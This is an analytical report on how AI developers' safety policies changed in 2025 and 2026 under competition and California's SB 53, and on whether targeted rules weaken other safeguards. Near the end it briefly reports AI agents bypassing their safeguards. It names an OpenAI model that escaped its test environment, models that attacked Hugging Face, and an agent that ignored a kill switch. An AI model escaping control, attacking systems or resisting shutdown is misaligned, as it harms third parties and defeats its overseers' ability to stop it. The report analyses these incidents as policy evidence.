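Employers have paid enormous sums to recruit AI researchers. In June 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. Even if Bosworth was right, Meta evidently believed that money could attract the researchers it wanted most.

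In a 2025 report on technology hiring, the venture capital firm SignalFire tracked engineers' moves between AI companies. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

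If engineers generally disliked working under strict safety terms, Anthropic should have struggled to attract them, since it has presented itself from the start as the more careful company. But the figures don't show that its safety terms were the attraction. Anthropic was growing quickly, its shares were gaining value, and it had fewer people to lose because it was smaller than its rivals. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff, so a company doesn't need Anthropic's particular policies to do well on this measure.

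People who explain why they left provide more direct evidence. Gulf News describes Anthropic as the creation of "OpenAI defectors worried about AI safety". Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had taken second place to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month. In cases like these, a developer's weak safety terms drove away some of its most valuable staff and helped a competitor.

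A strict developer can lose such people too. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He said he wanted to study poetry, so no rival gained from his departure.

Leike and Sharma worked on safety and are hardly typical of the engineers who train models. But strict safety terms can help a company hire even if most candidates don't care about them. Suppose 100 researchers choose between two employers that offer the same pay. Seventy ignore safety terms and split evenly, 20 choose the stricter employer and 10 choose the looser one. The stricter employer hires 55 of them. Both employers would then have a reason to tighten their terms.

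Pay could easily outweigh this advantage. If the looser employer offered much higher salaries and all 70 indifferent researchers accepted, it would hire 80 people and the stricter one only 20. It would then look as though researchers disliked strict terms, when most had chosen the job for its higher pay.

Other developers also compete for safety specialists. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese company ByteDance has set up an alignment and preparedness team and is recruiting researchers to study the risks of more capable AI. A developer with no serious safety programme would probably have more trouble hiring such specialists.

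Researchers sometimes support a rival's right to set strict terms without wanting to work there. Dozens of OpenAI and DeepMind employees filed a court brief in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to S&P Global. They acted in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would set a dangerous precedent for American technology companies. The brief shows sympathy for Anthropic but gives little indication of whether they would change jobs because of an employer's safety terms.

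Government rules can also affect where people work. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order would have locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. This probably overstates the effect, since some of those people have become American citizens. But an engineer who can't use the company's main product has a strong reason to leave, whatever the company's own terms are.

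On this evidence, talent is the most mobile of the three resources. Some safety researchers clearly favour strict safety terms, but it is hard to separate other engineers' preferences from the effect of pay. There is no good evidence that researchers as a group avoid careful employers.

### Whether investors punish strict terms

Investors can easily move capital before they commit it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI rushed to raise money from investors before Anthropic's public listing. OpenAI told them about faster revenue growth and possible further price cuts. It is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list its own shares as early as 2027.

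Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026. It had spent most of the year in a public fight over usage restrictions, and had warned at length in its prospectus that AI could cause a catastrophe. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when the wider market fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News.

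Strict safety terms didn't prevent Anthropic from raising money, but they may have lowered its valuation. Buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. The Paypers reports that they cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and then to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The timing suggests that the finances and the market caused these cuts. If safety terms also contributed, these figures don't show by how much.

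Investors also accepted an unusual lack of control. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally choose most of the company's board. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Each public share carries a vote, but the founders can outvote all of them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice". Shareholders who find the company too cautious can sell their shares but can't order it to release a model sooner.

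This protects strict terms from shareholders but not from the founders, who could still decide the company needed to move faster. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's filing for investors is weak evidence of what the company thought they wanted to hear. Mowshowitz finds that in the filing, Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and presents slower development as something the whole industry would have to adopt. Management may have expected investors to dislike expensive safety terms, or the company's lawyers may have wanted to avoid promises that could lead to lawsuits.

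On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded firmer, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company had set the offer price the day before, so the price can't reflect how investors valued this promise.

Most of the people who commented on safety in coverage of the listing were not investors. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, for instance, the business professor David Hsu says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that AI's abilities could outpace safety. Investors who bought anyway may have wanted the safeguards, ignored them, or expected Anthropic to drop them when they became expensive.

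Investors probably press harder against safety terms that delay sales than against those that only require spending. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which then raised about $79 billion more. A $100 million testing programme would cost less than 0.05% of that total. But $210 billion covers less than half of the lower estimate of Anthropic's compute commitments, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing. Six more weeks of testing would add little to testers' wages but could delay a great deal of revenue.

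Capital therefore moves easily, and investors have so far tolerated strict safety terms, but they haven't yet had to react to a publicly listed developer holding back a profitable model for months.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf investment

The best evidence that competition for capital can weaken a company's principles comes from Anthropic. In July 2025, *WIRED* published parts of an internal message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had turned away Saudi money the year before. Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but he estimated that the region had at least $100 billion to invest and thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

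He also described the problem in terms close to the theory's, as a race to the bottom in which AI companies gained an advantage by building ever closer ties with Gulf governments. Anthropic had wanted to prevent this race, but since the companies together had failed to do so, he thought holding out alone would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the company's $13 billion funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

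This supports the idea that a developer may relax a condition because its rivals already have. However, the condition concerned whose money Anthropic would accept, and the message didn't propose shorter tests or looser usage restrictions. Amodei wanted purely financial investments that would give Gulf governments no control. No targeted rule caused the change, so it isn't an example of a spillover.

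### A customer that wanted looser terms

Developers can compete for customers much as they compete for inputs such as compute. Anthropic's contracts with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded two uses of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) identifies them as mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement.

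In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In effect, the order limited how strict a supplier's usage restrictions could be. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use emergency powers to force it to drop its safeguards. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

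DW reported that the department's spokesman denied any interest in the two excluded uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei answered that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the law or the supplier should set the limits.

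OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clause, which allows the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The clause forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment announced on 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought.

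OpenAI accepted the general wording that Anthropic had rejected, but kept or added other safeguards. It runs the models only in the cloud, controls its own safety filters and involves its own staff in how the models are used. It argues that these measures make its agreement stricter than Anthropic's original contract. The amended wording on surveillance comes close to what Anthropic wanted. The weapons clause is weaker as a legal limit because it depends on what other rules require. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it, but the published clause gives a date only for a directive on testing and not for the rules on human control.

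On 3 March, the day after OpenAI announced its amendment, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) notes that the government had previously reserved this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August, a federal judge in California called one version of the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold a second version, which rests on another law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court didn't dispute the California judge's finding that Anthropic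 had no bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't require one. It also accepted that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may still use Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

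This is strong evidence that a large customer can demand looser terms and take its business to a rival, but weaker evidence about which terms the customer disliked. Within days, the department accepted OpenAI's limit on surveillance and let the company keep control of its own filters. The California ruling suggests that the department was also punishing Anthropic for its public statements. A developer that kept the same restrictions but avoided a public argument might have lost less.

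### What a stricter term costs

Anthropic has published several estimates of what its usage restrictions cost. Amodei wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The other estimates come from court filings collected in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026).

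| Anthropic's estimate | What would cause the loss |
|---|---|
| Several hundred million dollars in revenue | Refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party |
| More than $150 million a year | Losing current and expected defence department contracts |
| Most or all of more than $500 million in yearly public-sector revenue | Defence contractors also leaving |
| Several billion dollars in 2026 | All of the government's actions, including their effect on private customers |

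The $150 million figure comes closest to what the restrictions themselves cost Anthropic. The department had said it would buy only from companies that accepted any lawful use, so Anthropic would have lost those contracts even without the supply chain label. The larger losses come mainly from the label. For example, one financial technology customer cut a $10 million contract in half because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.

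Anthropic produced the court estimates to show that the government was harming it, so it had a reason to emphasise large losses. Its revenue has grown greatly since then. At the third-quarter rate of $17 billion every three months, $150 million a year is about 0.2% of its sales. This growth doesn't prove the larger estimates wrong, because sales might have grown faster without the dispute.

Anthropic's finance chief also told the court that the designation would make raising money more expensive, but the quoted filings give no figure. None of these estimates shows how much compute, talent or capital a developer loses when it makes a safety term stricter. The earlier worked examples used an invented number for this loss.

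Researchers could estimate how talent responds to safety terms by asking engineers to choose between hypothetical job offers that differ in salary and release policy. If candidates would accept $20,000 less to work for a company that tests its models for six weeks instead of four, the stricter term attracts them. For capital, Anthropic's listing makes it possible to see how its share price moves when the company announces a longer test. A fall in the price would be hard to interpret, because investors might dislike the delay or might have just learned that the model was more dangerous than they thought.

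## How developers changed their own safety policies as rules arrived

Several AI developers weakened their published safety policies in 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards weren't ready. Much of this weakening began before the laws did, and where companies gave reasons, they mostly cited their rivals. Laws can also give companies a reason to weaken their policies. A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise mainly risks its reputation, but if a state can fine it for breaking the promise, it may promise less or keep its strictest promises out of the document that the law covers. The only change clearly made in response to a targeted rule is Anthropic's decision to write a separate document for California's SB 53, which may have weakened or strengthened its promises.

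### Why a company might promise less

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. An invented example shows how this could discourage promises. A developer is deciding whether to promise six weeks of cyber testing for every new model. The promise would earn it trust worth V from customers and staff. There is also a probability q that six weeks will later become too expensive, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model. The developer would then look for the cheapest way out, so

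value of the promise = V − q × cost of the cheapest way out

Suppose the promise brings the developer a benefit V of 4, and the chance of trouble q is 20%. If trouble comes, testing for the full six weeks would cost 50 in lost sales, while quietly breaking the promise would cost only 10 on average, because outsiders might never find out. Without a law, the promise is worth 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the developer makes it and breaks it if trouble comes.

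If a law adds an expected fine of 30, breaking the promise brings a total loss of 40. Making the promise is then worth 4 − 8 = −4, so the developer does not promise six weeks. SB 53 is less strict because a developer can openly lower its promise. If the embarrassment of doing so amounts to a loss of 15, the promise is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the developer still makes it.

| Situation | Trust gained (V) | Cheapest way out | Value of the promise |
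|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 4 | Break it quietly, 10 | 2 |
| Fine, no right to revise | 4 | Break it and risk the fine, 40 | −4 |
| Fine, with a right to revise | 4 | Revise it openly, 15 | 1 |
| The same, but people trust an enforceable promise twice as much | 8 | Revise it openly, 15 | 5 |

A right to revise doesn't help a developer that breaks its promise by accident or interprets it differently from the regulator. If there is a 10% chance of such a dispute, with a loss of 30, the value of the promise in the third row falls from 1 to −2. The developer could lower this risk by promising "appropriate" testing, since it is hard to prove that four weeks is inappropriate. It might still test for six weeks, but the public would no longer have a specific promise.

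### Legal risk beyond SB 53

General consumer law can also turn a public promise into a legal risk. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and calls these assurances misleading, a charge that would be harder to bring against a company that had never made them.

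The possible penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it instead counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

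OpenAI's spokesman said California's lawsuit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

Promising less would protect a company from only some of the claims in this suit. The state also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, and that claim is about the danger OpenAI created, not what it promised. A developer that dropped its safeguards along with its promises would be more exposed to such a claim.

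Lawsuits could also discourage companies from being frank about danger. Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under an unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them, including a statement in Anthropic's filing for investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Securities law pushes companies to disclose such risks to investors, but a lawyer who has read this complaint might advise against publishing more warnings than the law requires.

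### Why an enforceable promise can be worth more

The case for enforcement is that people have more reason to believe a promise when breaking it is illegal. When Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Such a law helps companies that intend to keep their word, because rivals can no longer win the same trust with empty promises.

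Trust in voluntary promises was low by early 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by rewriting its policy, and that some no longer believed any lab's safety promises. If customers and staff share this distrust, V is close to zero for every developer, and a law that makes promises credible could raise it substantially.

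SB 53 offers this benefit only in part, because a developer can still abandon a promise if it does so openly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, says the law at minimum requires developers to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main changes to developers' policies and practices. The entry for Meta relies on findings from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

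| Date | Change | Direction | Developer's stated reason | Main rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards depend partly on what other developers do | Looser | Safeguards protect society only if others adopt them too | No framework law in force |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's risky release | Looser | The release may already have changed the risk | No framework law in force; EU duties due in August |
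| August 2025 | xAI publishes its safety policy | Stricter on paper | Finishes a draft from February | EU duties for general-purpose models |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind covers manipulation and more internal uses of its models | Stricter | Better understanding of these risks | EU duties; SB 53 signed a week later |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy | Unclear | To comply with SB 53 and keep a voluntary policy alongside it | EU duties; SB 53 due on 1 January |
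| February 2026 | OpenAI applies a narrow reading of its safeguards for risky cyber models | Looser, critics say | The wording was "ambiguous" | EU duties and SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge and adds public risk reports | Mixed | Rivals, and a lack of wider regulation | EU duties and SB 53 |
| By July 2026 | Meta weakens or abandons its promise to pause | Looser | None reported | EU duties and SB 53 |
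| July 2026 | OpenAI pauses a model that escaped its test environment | Stricter in practice | The escape | EU duties and SB 53 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training after an agent bypasses its safeguards | Stricter in practice | The security failure | EU duties and SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | Stricter | Recent incidents and the pace of development | EU duties and SB 53 |

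### Exceptions for rivals

Before any American state required a safety framework, developers were already making their safety promises depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the policy's exceptions grew. The policy first let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in that case.

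In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its use of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published that April, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI set more conditions than Google DeepMind did, but it would decide for itself whether it had met them.

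These clauses are poor evidence of a spillover from SB 53, which gained its framework requirement only in July 2025. Developers may still have expected some law, since California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), and the EU had already adopted its AI Act. But the clauses are about competition, and a company worried only about fines would also have wanted exceptions for other problems, such as a shortage of testers.

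Anthropic had also begun relaxing other terms of its safety policy before SB 53 took effect. It doubled one of the intervals that trigger a full evaluation, from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

SB 53 now requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so it also allows them to use the exceptions in those frameworks. If OpenAI's framework still allows it to lower a safeguard after a rival's release, doing so under the stated conditions wouldn't violate SB 53.

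### Anthropic's two documents

Before SB 53, Anthropic had one main policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the new law. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic writes that it wants the policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it will handle other legal duties in separate documents. SB 53 and the voluntary policy also define catastrophe differently. SB 53 includes an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, while the policy covers dangers on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that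 cost $2 billion could count under the law but would probably be too small for the policy.

SB 53 clearly caused Anthropic to write the second document, but the effect on safety is harder to judge. The duty to follow a published framework probably doesn't cover promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, though a false statement about one could still break the law. On this reading, having two documents lets Anthropic make ambitious promises without risking a fine for missing them.

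But the compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed these risks from its voluntary policy in February 2026 without explaining why. If Anthropic removed them because the compliance framework already covered them, SB 53 shortened the voluntary policy but gave the state a way to enforce promises on the same subjects. That could benefit the public, but confirming it would require comparing the safeguards in both documents and the testing behind them, because a list of subjects doesn't show how strong the promises are.

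The separation may also help preserve strong voluntary promises. Anthropic can keep its more ambitious goals in the voluntary document. If it had only one document, its lawyers might have insisted on removing every goal the company could miss. But outsiders now have to check which document contains a promise before they know whether the state can enforce it.

### What happened to the pause pledge

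Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its safety levels required it "to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind its models (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this pledge but kept or added others.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, with an exception if rivals lack equivalent ones | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
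| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by governments | Promised for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written safety case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's work | No such case promised, and a much higher threshold |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, which can include internal models |

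Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when competition is most likely to tempt a developer to cut corners.

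Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

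Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, add another reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. At first they criticised the new policy, but they came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave a promise in place that it won't fulfil. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

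Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge does not appear to be a spillover from SB 53, although it came less than two months after the law took effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started in early 2025, several months before SB 53 required anyone to follow a framework. Dropping the pledge also did little to reduce Anthropic's risk of a fine under SB 53, because the company had already declared that the document containing it was voluntary. Anthropic had also publicly endorsed the bill in September 2025.

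Some of the wording looks like a cautious lawyer's choice. Anthropic calls the targets in its new safety roadmap public goals and "not hard commitments". It may have wanted to avoid lawsuits, or another dispute about whether it had broken its word. Pressure from rivals still explains the loss of the pledge better than SB 53 does.

SB 53 does not require any company to pause, but no American law did before it, so the lack of wider regulation is not a spillover either.

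The new risk reports could be a positive spillover from regulation. Williams and Freund observe that the reports' contents broadly match what companies are already expected to report to the authorities under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. A developer that has to prepare such an assessment could plausibly publish a version of it with little extra work, but Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for the reports.

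Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and, according to the company and the policy's latest text, five more between February and July 2026. The latest, version 3.4, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Frequent changes may mean that the company is learning quickly, but they also make it harder to rely on any particular promise.

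### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. In February 2025, for instance, Meta had said it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level if it couldn't reduce the risk. The finding suggests an industry-wide trend, but KQED doesn't report when or why each company changed its promise, so its report doesn't establish whether any of them was responding to a law.

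The similar trend at four companies has several possible explanations. SB 53 applies to all of them, but they also compete with one another and may have copied Anthropic. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. This supports competition as the explanation for Google DeepMind's changes, but only weakly, because executives have reason to blame their competitors.

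Google DeepMind broadened its safety policy in September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. It added the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models that it uses only internally. A company mainly trying to reduce its legal exposure would probably not have expanded its policy then. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect in August and may have encouraged the change, but Google DeepMind presented it as the result of research.

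xAI had a different problem. It published its safety policy in August 2025 and broke it soon afterwards by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation in company documents. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the company faced no fine under it. A similar violation today could lead to a penalty, though that prospect might also encourage xAI to write a weaker policy.

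### The first alleged breach of SB 53

OpenAI faced this kind of accusation five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cyber risk level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

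OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on approximate tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

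OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and explained its meaning in the safety report for the new model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and said OpenAI should have updated the framework before the release if it wanted a different rule. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new text with a justification if it was changing the rule, but not if it was only explaining what the framework had always meant.

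California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An October 2026 press release from the California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, lists investigations into the Hugging Face attack and into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, but doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. No penalty or official finding on this accusation is publicly known.

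The dispute is relevant to spillovers because OpenAI relied on a narrow reading of its own promise after the promise became enforceable, which a company under legal threat has a strong reason to do. But OpenAI says it read the clause the same way before SB 53, which may be true, and commercial pressure to release a strong coding model would also have favoured that reading. The case therefore shows how a developer can defend itself under SB 53, but not that the law led OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

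The outcome could still influence how other developers write their safety policies. If vague wording proves to be a good defence, their lawyers will have a reason to prefer it. If a court fines OpenAI for failing to follow a vague clause, other developers may write clearer clauses, though perhaps with lower standards.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

Developers also became more cautious in practice during 2026, even as their written promises to pause grew weaker. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its isolated test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to KQED. A day later, OpenAI announced that other models had attacked Hugging Face. In September, it paused training after an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over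 rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

Security incidents are the obvious explanation for these pauses, because each pause followed a particular failure, and SB 53 explains little. KQED reports that the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face had already revealed the break-in, so OpenAI could not easily have kept it secret anyway.

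Other legal pressure may have contributed to the September pause. California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack that month, and the US Federal Trade Commission was examining several AI companies, according to Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*. But these inquiries were about the incidents, and OpenAI would have had reason to pause even without regulators' scrutiny.

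In the same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Tom's Hardware attributes Amodei's wider proposal for a coordinated slowdown to the recent incidents. California was also tightening its rules at about this time. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions two new state laws on AI safeguards and an order for research into a kill switch. Companies that expected mandatory audits could have volunteered for outside scrutiny early, to gain trust or to influence the details of the audits. This would be a positive effect of regulation, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents.

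Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was willing to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but not to slow down alone. Admitting evaluators takes staff time and exposes some secrets, but it needn't delay a release. Slowing down alone could lose Anthropic customers to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic therefore promised to slow down only if its rivals did too, much as it had done with its pause pledge in February.

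## How rules can be written to limit weakening elsewhere

Lawmakers who worry that a targeted rule will weaken other safety practices can regulate more of those practices, or they can make it harder for developers to weaken the ones left unregulated. The right remedy depends on why a developer would cut an unregulated practice such as cyber testing, since a rule that reduces competition won't help a company that is short of testers. The most direct remedy, used in trade agreements, is a ban on lowering existing standards, but complainants have struggled when they had to prove that the weakening affected trade. A narrow rule without any of these remedies can still be worth passing if it weakens other practices only slightly and doesn't delay a broader law for long.

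### Covering more companies and more risks

A rule that covers only some developers can drive investors and engineers to the others, and the covered developers may then loosen other terms to win them back. Lawmakers can avoid this by binding every competitor, and can reach foreign ones by regulating every model sold in their market. Such a rule is hardest on small developers, which must spread the fixed cost of a filter over fewer customers. Abiri describes a fear of losing to a rival power, and governments that share it may also be unwilling to bind every competitor.

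Even if every developer has to build an image filter, they can still compete by testing less and releasing sooner. To slow this race, a rule has to limit how soon they can release, for example by requiring six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A developer might spend those weeks on marketing, but it could no longer release the model sooner by cutting its tests. But harmless models and urgent repairs would have to wait too, unless the law exempted them.

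If a developer leaves safety work to its business customers, a law that sets minimum safety standards for both can make the product safer and both companies better off. But setting both standards low can backfire, so the regulator needs to know roughly what each company would do without the law.

When developers weaken other safeguards because their safety budgets are limited, lawmakers could set a standard for overall risk instead of requiring a particular safeguard. A developer that cut cyber testing to pay for an image filter would then have to show that total risk hadn't risen, which is difficult with current tests. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A developer might therefore get a better safety score by releasing a more capable model, even if that model was more dangerous.

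An overall standard also lets developers trade one risk for another, even though there is no agreed way to compare the two. A regulator could set a separate limit for each major risk, but that would amount to most of the broad law that lawmakers hoped to avoid.

### Liability and insurance

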